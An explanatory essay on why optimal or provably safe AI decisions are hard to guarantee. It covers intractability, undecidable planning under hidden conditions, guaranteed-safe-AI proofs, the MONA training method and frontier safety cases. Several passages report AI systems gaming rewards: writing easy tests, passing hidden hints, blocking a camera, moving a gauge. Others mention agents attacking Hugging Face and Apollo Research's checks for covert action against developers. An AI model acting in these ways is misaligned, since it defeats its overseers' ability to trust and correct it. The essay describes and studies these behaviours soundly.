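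An agent that can choose any combination of 60 projects on a river has 2^60 options, or about a quintillion. Adding up the value of each project separately may not give the value of a combination, since a canal may change what a dam is worth. Anyone with the values can quickly check that a proposed combination is worth 200 units, but to show that it is the best, they have to rule out every other combination unless they know something about how the projects interact.

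Stenseke surveys problems like this for several moral theories and finds that most are intractable, meaning roughly that the time needed to solve them grows exponentially or faster with their size. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. Most of the evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because intractability usually concerns the worst case, which a particular agent may never face, and many of the results depend on a widely believed but unproved conjecture. Still, he is right that an agent with little time to decide, such as a self-driving ambulance, must often settle for a good option instead of the best one.

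The difficulty is more fundamental when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose the silt is hidden and the agent sees only unreliable signs of it, such as cloudy water. A good plan may then depend on all the signs the agent has seen so far. In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that if the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide, for every model of this kind, whether some plan reaches its goal with more than a given probability. This holds even if the model has finitely many hidden conditions and the algorithm has all the probabilities.

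The reason is again Turing's halting problem. A plan can list the steps of a supposed run of a computer program, up to the point where the program stops. One can design a model that makes random checks on this transcript and gives the plan a high probability of success only if the transcript is correct. A good plan then exists if and only if the program stops.

A search through longer and longer plans will eventually find one that beats the given probability if such a plan exists, but may never end if none does. Suppose the agent can also choose, on the first day only, a lottery that reaches the goal with exactly the given probability. The lottery is optimal if and only if no plan beats that probability. So no algorithm can decide, for every model of this kind, whether the lottery is optimal, although if it isn't, a search will eventually find a better plan.

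A limit on the number of steps makes the problem solvable, but it can still be very costly. With two possible actions and two possible signs each day, a plan has to name an action for every sequence of signs that the agent might have seen so far:

| Days | Sequences of signs to plan for | Possible plans |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

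An algorithm can avoid listing all the plans by working backwards from the last day, but the number of sequences still roughly doubles with each extra day.

Discounting helps too, because planners can bound the value of later periods, so an agent can plan for a finite number of periods and still come close to the best possible value. But planning for even 50 periods could mean considering about 10¹⁵ sequences. Madani and colleagues showed that, even with discounting, no general algorithm can determine whether the best plan's value exceeds a given value. If the two are equal, increasingly accurate approximations will never reveal it. Without discounting, no general algorithm can answer even the approximate question. So if some conditions are hidden and there is no final date, developers who discount can always find a plan that is provably close to optimal in their model, but they may be unable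 to prove that any plan is exactly optimal.

### Guarantees within a stated model

Since a proof about outcomes always depends on a model, developers could state the model openly and let others criticise it. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts: a world model, which describes how an AI system's actions affect the world; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme.

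The reservoir proof is attractive because it uses no probabilities, so people whose credences differ widely can all accept it. Its model allows every possible sequence of daily inflows from 0 to 20 units. Critics can therefore focus on the assumption that the inflow never exceeds 20. Suppose they think there is up to a one-in-a-million chance each day that it will. A century has about 36,525 days, so the chance of at least one such inflow is at most about 3.7 per cent, and the proof then gives the same bound on the probability of an overflow within the century.

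A more cautious model makes the assumption more likely to hold but may make the proof impossible. If the model allows an inflow of 30 units a day, the water may rise by 5 units every day even with the gate fully open, so developers can't prove that any agent will prevent an overflow.

The approach is better suited to proving safety than optimality. To prove a limit on the water level, developers need a model that includes everything the river might do. The proof still holds if the model also includes some things the river would never do. Such a model might put the dam's value between 40 and 70 units and the wetland's between 45 and 55. Both could be safe, but the model doesn't show which is better. Developers would have to narrow the ranges, and they will never have results from the option they reject.

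### Rewarding approval instead of later outcomes

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2025) proposed a method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), that changes what developers train an agent to pursue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so an agent may learn long plans that earn high rewards in ways its developers never wanted. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for the approval of an overseer. The overseer looks ahead and judges whether the action seems wise.

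Suppose an agent can move a water gauge in spring to a place where it will give flattering readings in summer. The agent would get a summer reward of 5 for leaving the gauge alone and 9 for moving it, so ordinary training favours moving it. If the overseer gives an approval of 1 for leaving the gauge and 0 for moving it without a good reason, MONA favours leaving it, because its calculation excludes the summer reward.

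Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for code and then wrote the code, and ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, a model processed loan applications in two steps, and ordinary training taught it to pass hidden hints about a sensitive fact from the first step to the second. In the third, a simulated agent earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected the first box arriving. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and push in more boxes. Models trained with MONA avoided these strategies.

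The main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good long-term strategy from its results if the overseer doesn't understand why the steps help. For example, flushing a silted dam yields nothing for a decade. If the overseer knows nothing about silt and disapproves of flushing, the agent will keep running the dam, so the dam will be worth 2 / (1 − 0.5) = 4 units instead of 5.

MONA is a training method, so it proves nothing about consequences. The experiments are good evidence that it can prevent some bad multi-step plans, at least in settings where the researchers know what a bad plan looks like. But MONA makes the agent's choices depend on the overseer's forecasts, which are as hard to check as the agent's own.

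### What developers now try to show

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, or "frontier" models, mostly aim for something less than proof. They have begun to write safety cases, a practice they took from safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic, one of the companies, considers it probably infeasible to guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system mathematically, and thinks a safety case should ideally establish a bound on the probability of catastrophe. The companies' broader safety policies have a similar aim, which METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

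Anthropic's competitor OpenAI took up the idea after some of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an aspiration and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, reported that the guidelines did not cover deployment. The recommendations included that developers avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and use monitors that can pause a run automatically.

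By November, OpenAI counted safety cases among its new processes. It also wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it depended heavily on containment because it could not yet fully rely on alignment (a model's tendency to act as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) covers a later proposal from the company that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models were about to cross a set capability threshold.

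These standards concern acceptable risk, not optimality. Bounding the probability of catastrophe doesn't require comparing the agent's choice with the options it rejected. If the dam and the wetland each have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe, both may pass, and passing is no reason to prefer one to the other. Doing nothing might pass more easily than either.

Even this standard is hard to meet by testing alone. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, developers would need about 30,000 independent trials with no catastrophe, and the trials would have to resemble real use. A safety case therefore usually has to combine many kinds of evidence.

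*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will investigate whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess whether training gave the models an incentive to do this, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether the models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. A model could do well on all four questions and still make poor decisions about matters such as whether to build a dam.
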